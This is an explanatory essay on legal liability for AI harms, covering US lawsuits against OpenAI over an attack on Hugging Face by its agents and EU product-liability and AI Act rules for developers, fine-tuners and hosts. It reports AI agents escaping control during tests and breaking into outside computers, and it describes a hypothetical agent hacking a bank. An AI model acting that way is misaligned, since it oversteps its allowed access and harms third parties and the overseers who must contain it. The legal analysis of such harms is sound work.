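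A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 29 September. It wants a court order against further break-ins rather than damages. LASST was not hacked, as far as it knows (California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026)). It has to show its own injury, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. A court could dismiss the case on that point without deciding whether OpenAI broke the law. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

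LASST relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, which includes fine-tuners and deploying businesses. A chip maker or a host that only stores models may fall outside it. The law removes only that defence, and plaintiffs must still prove their case. LASST alleges that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's computers, which may be hard to prove if no employee realised what the agents were doing.

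### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a whole community. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

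The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count many more violations, such as one for every customer OpenAI misled. Even then, a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, or the state's demand for any profits from the alleged violations, could matter more than the penalties. The state also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, but this may do little for Hugging Face, whose losses are probably mostly repair costs and staff time.

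Four days before Bonta sued, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Atkins (2026), *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Like LASST, they want to prevent future harm rather than recover a victim's losses.

### Three ways to divide the loss

Suppose a similar attack costs the victim $100 million, and a court finds the developer 80 per cent at fault, the maker of the flawed software 10 per cent, the owner of the unsecured access point 5 per cent and the victim 5 per cent. These invented figures are not estimates for the firms in the Hugging Face case. The victim bears $5 million of the loss and can claim the other $95 million.

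The law could make the developer pay the whole $95 million first and then seek reimbursement from the other two firms. It could instead make each firm pay only its own share. Joint and several liability would let the victim collect the full amount from any of the three. The table shows how much the victim would collect, assuming the other two firms can pay what they owe.

| Rule | Developer can pay in full | Developer has only $20m |
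|---|---|---|
| Developer pays first, and the victim cannot sue the others | $95m | $20m |
| Each firm pays its own share | $95m | $35m |
| Joint and several liability | $95m | $95m |

If the developer can pay in full, each firm ends up bearing the same amount under all three rules. But when each firm pays only its share, the victim has to find every firm and prove what it did wrong. Making the developer pay first shifts that work to the developer, which has the best information. In an attack by agents, much of the evidence is in the developer's records, which is why Delangue asked for them.

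If the developer has only $20 million, it pays less than its own $80 million share and has no claim against the other two firms, so they pay nothing. Joint and several liability fully compensates the victim, but the other two firms must pay $75 million between them even though they bear only 15 per cent of the fault. A software maker facing that risk might refuse to sell to AI laboratories, much as DuPont left the implant market. A compromise would make the developer pay first and let the victim collect any shortfall from the other firms, up to their own shares. The victim would then receive $35 million in total.

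California generally applies joint and several liability to economic losses and divides damages for pain and suffering by fault. A company like Hugging Face could therefore usually collect its full economic loss from OpenAI, after a deduction for any fault of its own.

### When a contractor runs the test

Responsibility is harder to divide when a developer hires a contractor to run the test. Suppose the contractor connects the test to the internet by mistake, and an agent breaks into a bank and causes $100 million of losses. The developer blames the contractor's configuration. A court finds the contractor 70 per cent at fault, but the contractor has only $5 million.

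If each firm pays its own share, the bank collects $30 million from the developer and $5 million from the contractor. If the developer pays first, the bank collects the full $100 million and the developer recovers $5 million from the contractor. The contractor loses $5 million either way, but the developer's cost rises from $30 million to $95 million, so it has much more reason to check the configuration and to choose a contractor that can pay for its mistakes.

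American courts do not usually hold a company liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but they make exceptions for especially dangerous work. The bank could argue that testing an agent's ability to hack is such work. It could also sue over the developer's own negligence if the developer had switched off safeguards, failed to check the contractor's work or ignored earlier escapes.

Making the developer pay first is less suitable when a stranger has modified an open-weight model, because the developer has no record of what the stranger did and may never find anyone to recover the money from. The payment would still compensate victims and might make the developer more careful about publishing its next model.

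## European law: how liability is split when a model is modified and hosted

The European Union has settled by statute several questions that *Garcia* left open. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, software is a product and victims can sue the makers of defective components. Neither contracts nor national laws can cap what a victim recovers under it. The directive covers products first supplied in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The AI Act, the EU's safety law for artificial intelligence, adds duties and fines but gives victims no separate right to damages.

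A directive works through national laws. Germany published its new law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so an Austrian patient may at first have to rely on the old law.

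### What a victim has to prove

Under the *Directive on liability for defective products*, a manufacturer is liable without proof of carelessness if its product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals, which explain the Directive's articles, apply this rule to AI systems whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. They add that a company whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

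The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. The court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

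In technically complex cases, a victim who faces excessive difficulties needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Someone injured by an AI system doesn't have to explain how it works. The defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

German courts can also order evidence from firms outside the lawsuit, such as suppliers and software providers. This could help a victim who sues a chatbot company but needs test results from the model's developer. However, A&O Shearman note that an outside firm can withhold trade secrets, and that its refusal creates no presumption of a defect.

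A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing by failing to look for a flaw that others could have found. A developer that still controls the model also has to keep up with new research. But the defence might cover some serious AI failures, because researchers can't yet detect every dangerous behaviour. National governments can remove the defence for particular types of product if they can justify it.

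Obeying safety rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect. A developer that meets every requirement can therefore still owe damages, whereas the Illinois bill would have protected a developer that published its safety documents.

### The end of the 1985 ceiling

The earlier law, *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), let each country cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, a unit later replaced one-to-one by the euro. The option was a concession to the minority of countries with a tradition of such caps.

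The old type of liability cap would be particularly bad for victims of AI, because a single flaw can injure so many of them. Suppose a flaw in a medical AI model injures 1,000 patients and costs each of them €200,000, for a total of €200 million. Under a €70 million cap, they would recover an average of €70,000 each, or 35 per cent of their losses.

The new directive forbids national caps on liability. Germany had one, and its government's draft law removed it without a replacement, according to *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Schäfer, 2026). Parliament later changed only the draft's rules on evidence.

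Contracts can't limit these claims either. A European consumer injured by a defective chatbot could therefore claim the full loss, even if the developer's terms capped its liability at $100.

The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, so a developer that can't pay damages would still leave victims uncompensated. If the liable firms are insolvent, a country can choose to compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. Claims expire ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

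### Which losses and claimants the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people but not companies can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. The directive excludes property used only for work, and data used for work even if the owner also uses it privately. Purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination don't give rise to a claim by themselves.

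Hugging Face could not have used the directive to sue over the attack by OpenAI's agents. In the earlier warehouse fire, the neighbouring business could not use it to claim its $6 million, but an employee could claim for burns. The reporter whose AI agent bought eggs would have no claim under the directive because he lost only money.

These victims must rely on contracts or other national law, which often requires proof of negligence. A developer can still cap what it owes a business customer, as far as national law allows. The ban on caps therefore covers injuries well but leaves out many of the losses from a cyberattack. For example, if an AI agent shut down a power grid, most of the harm might be lost production.

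### When a fine-tuner becomes a manufacturer

A company that develops a product, or sells it under its own name, is a manufacturer. So is anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially.

Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial. If it doesn't, a substantial modification is one that changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and that also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. Training a general chatbot to recommend drug doses could easily meet both conditions.

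Under the first condition, the fine-tuner might not count as a manufacturer if the developer's risk assessment had foreseen medical fine-tuning. It would probably still count as one if it sold the chatbot under its own name, but might not if it kept the developer's name.

A modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product it had not changed. This is easy to prove if someone replaces a car's brakes and the airbag fails. It is harder with an AI model, because a small amount of extra training on one subject can change the model's answers on others.

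Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and the manufacturer can't then argue that the defect arose later. Many open-weight licences expressly allow fine-tuning, so a victim could argue that the developer authorised whatever the fine-tuner did and is liable for any harm that results.

The developer would reply that general permission to modify a model is not consent to a particular change. The recitals lend this some support, since under them a manufacturer does not consent to another firm's component merely by making it technically possible to connect one. But that passage concerns connecting components, and a licence that permits modification does more than make it technically possible. The developer's argument seems stronger for a change it could not have known about, such as the removal of safeguards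 in breach of its stated rules.

### Free models outside commerce

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading a model to a public repository does not by itself count as commercial, but charging for the model does, as does requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

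A university that publishes a model's weights would normally be exempt. A company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker case for exemption, because supply in the course of business counts as commercial even if it is free. Some open-weight licences also restrict how people use the model, so models released under them may not qualify as free software.

If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product and the software is flawed, the directive lets victims sue the business but not the software's author, so the business has a reason to test free models before using them. The exemption also protects a hobbyist who strips out a model's safeguards and publishes the result for free, though victims could still sue the hobbyist for negligence.

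### The AI Act's test for fine-tuners

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the firm that develops a model or system and puts it on the market. A fine-tuner becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if it changes the model significantly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure this by computing power. As a rule of thumb, the fine-tuner must have used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original:

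C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

If the fine-tuner does not know how much computation the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk (the act's category for the most powerful models) and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

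A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the fine-tuner takes on all the duties for such models and must notify the Commission (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*).

Computation is a poor guide to danger, though it is easy to measure and the high threshold spares small firms a lot of paperwork. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in its original training, so a fine-tuner could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider. The Product Liability Directive covers such changes better because its test concerns the hazard, but it applies only if the fine-tuner supplies the model commercially.

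A firm can have duties under the AI Act without crossing the threshold. If it builds a finished application on someone else's model, it is the provider of that AI system. Under the act as adopted in 2024, a firm also becomes the provider of an existing system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

### A medical chatbot under both laws

Suppose a large company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes the weights to promote its paid services. A start-up fine-tunes the model for medical advice with 10²¹ operations and sells it to the public as an app under its own name. It runs the app on a cloud provider's computers. In 2027 a patient follows the app's advice to take ten times the right dose of a drug, and she suffers €400,000 of injury and lost income. All three firms are in the EU.

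When the developer publishes the weights, it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Providers of free models can be exempt from some duties, but PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that making money from a model can end the exemption. Under the Product Liability Directive, the developer is probably a manufacturer, since the release serves its business.

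The start-up's fine-tuning used a thousandth of the computation that would make it the provider of the general-purpose model. The developer therefore keeps the duties for the model, while the start-up has those for the finished AI system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this division. The app may also count as a medical device, which would subject it to stricter safety rules. Under the Product Liability Directive, the start-up is a manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name, regardless of how much computation it used.

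The cloud company does not become a "provider" under the AI Act merely by renting out computers. What it might owe the patient depends on whether its own service was at fault.

| Cause of the wrong dose | Who owes the patient €400,000 |
|---|---|
| The original model already gave dangerous doses | The start-up and the developer, jointly and severally |
| The start-up trained the model on wrong doses | The start-up |
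| A fault in the cloud service corrupted the app's answers | The start-up, and possibly the cloud provider |

The developer is liable in the first case because its model is a defective component of the app. The directive has no equivalent of the American component rule's test of whether the developer of a sound model helped to integrate it into the finished product. In the second case, the developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the app's design, unless a court accepts the argument that the developer's licence authorised the change. In the third, the patient could claim that hosting is a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't work, and that the cloud provider supplied a defective component.

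The start-up might reply that it gave the patient information, which is not a product under the directive. Similarly, Kosmo's *Schluss mit dem 500-Euro-Selbstbehalt*, an article on the Austrian draft, explains that a wrong chatbot answer does not by itself justify a claim. But the patient has a good response, because the exclusion covers the content of files such as e-books, whereas the app calculated a dose for her. People can also expect a medical app not to recommend ten times the safe amount. Courts will have to decide when an answer is a malfunction rather than information.

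The AI Act can help the patient indirectly. If the start-up had broken one of the Act's safety rules meant to prevent such injuries, the court would presume that the app was defective, and the start-up would have to prove otherwise.

### Where the hosting exemption applies

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, protects a host from liability for information a customer stores with it. The host loses this protection if it knows the information is illegal and doesn't act quickly to remove it. For damages claims, knowing of facts that make the illegality obvious is enough to count as knowledge.

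As with Section 230 in the United States, a website that only stores model files has a better claim to protection than the cloud provider in the example, whose computers produced the harmful answer. Whether the European exemption covers the cloud provider is just as unsettled.

If the patient had warned the cloud provider about the app and it had done nothing, it would lose the exemption, but she would still need a legal ground for her claim, such as negligence. But a host that sells the model under its own name is a manufacturer and can't rely on the exemption.

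An online marketplace that sells the start-up's app could be liable in the same way as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would have reason to believe that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, provides the app. The marketplace must also have failed to name a responsible firm in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

A cloud company may face more risk if the developer is outside the EU, because victims can then also sue the importer, the firm that first supplies the product in the EU. A European cloud company that offers a Chinese or American model to its customers could be an importer and liable for the model's defects, however careful it was. This would give victims someone they can reach and give the cloud company a reason to choose its models carefully. If people download the weights from a foreign website, there may be no importer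 to sue.

### Who bears the loss in the end

Suppose both the developer and the start-up are liable. The patient collects the whole €400,000 from the developer, and a national court decides that the start-up should reimburse half. If the start-up has only €50,000, the developer recovers that amount and bears the other €350,000.

If the start-up pays first, it may be unable to recover anything from the developer, because open-weight licences usually disclaim liability and the directive's ban on such clauses protects only the injured person, here the patient. The start-up could therefore pay for a flaw it did not create and may have been unable to find. This also gives the developer less reason to correct the flaw than its joint liability suggests.

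The directive has one special rule on recourse, which favours small software suppliers. Suppose the start-up sells its model to a maker of hospital equipment instead of the public. If the start-up is a small enterprise (fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly revenue or assets), the equipment maker can agree never to seek reimbursement from it for a defect in the model. An injured patient can still sue the start-up directly.

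Without the rule, some small firms might leave the market for fear of a large customer's claims. The rule also makes the equipment maker more careful about testing what it buys. The start-up's size is assessed only when it puts the software on the market, and partner and parent companies count towards the limit, so a large cloud company can't use the rule through a small subsidiary.

### The AI Act's fines and test programmes

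The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, caps each fine at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice, such as certain kinds of social scoring | €35m or 7% |
| Breaking most other rules, including those for high-risk systems | €15m or 3% |
| Breaking the rules for general-purpose models | €15m or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5m or 1% |

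For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, except for violations of the rules on general-purpose models. If the start-up in the example has €2 million in revenue, its maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €60,000, less than the €400,000 it owes the patient.

A developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million for breaking the EU's rules on general-purpose models, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, a developer that spent $80 million on care when it should have spent $400 million gained $240 million a year. If the rules clearly required the larger amount, the expected European fine would exceed one year's gain whenever the chance of paying it was above 40 per cent.

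The act also limits fines in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes run by national authorities where companies can develop and test AI systems before selling them. The authorities can't fine a company for breaking the act during the test if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any harm the test does to others.

Unlike the exempt American nuclear laboratories, the company therefore still has a financial reason to prevent injuries, and officials can watch the test and suspend it if they find a serious risk that nobody can control. The exemption spares the start-up a possible €60,000 fine but not the larger threat of damages. That threat is weaker if the start-up is judgment-proof, so the officials' power to stop a test matters most when the possible harm is large.

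### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims that the new product rules would not cover. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive* lists the directive's main tools as lighter evidence requirements, court orders requiring AI providers to disclose information and, on certain conditions, a presumption that the fault had caused the harm. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

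Few governments wanted the proposed AI Liability Directive. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes diplomats as indifferent, partly because the Product Liability Directive was already being extended to software. The European Parliament's page tracking the bill, *AI liability directive*, reports that Parliament's internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

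The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). The technology industry had been pressing for simpler rules, and US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the decision, but that the proposal was already in trouble. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

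Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the proposed AI Liability Directive would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025)). Her criticism is fair, since countries could have implemented the directive in different ways, but withdrawing it doesn't make their laws more alike. MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* reports that some European lawmakers worry about the lack of a common framework for civil claims. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in 2024 that the product rules left enough "loopholes" to justify a second directive.

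If a hospital had used a sound version of the medical chatbot carelessly, for example by entering the wrong patient's weight, it would not be liable as a manufacturer. The patient would have to prove negligence under national law, without the help of the European rules on disclosure and presumptions. A company that lost money in an attack by someone else's AI agent would have the same difficulty.
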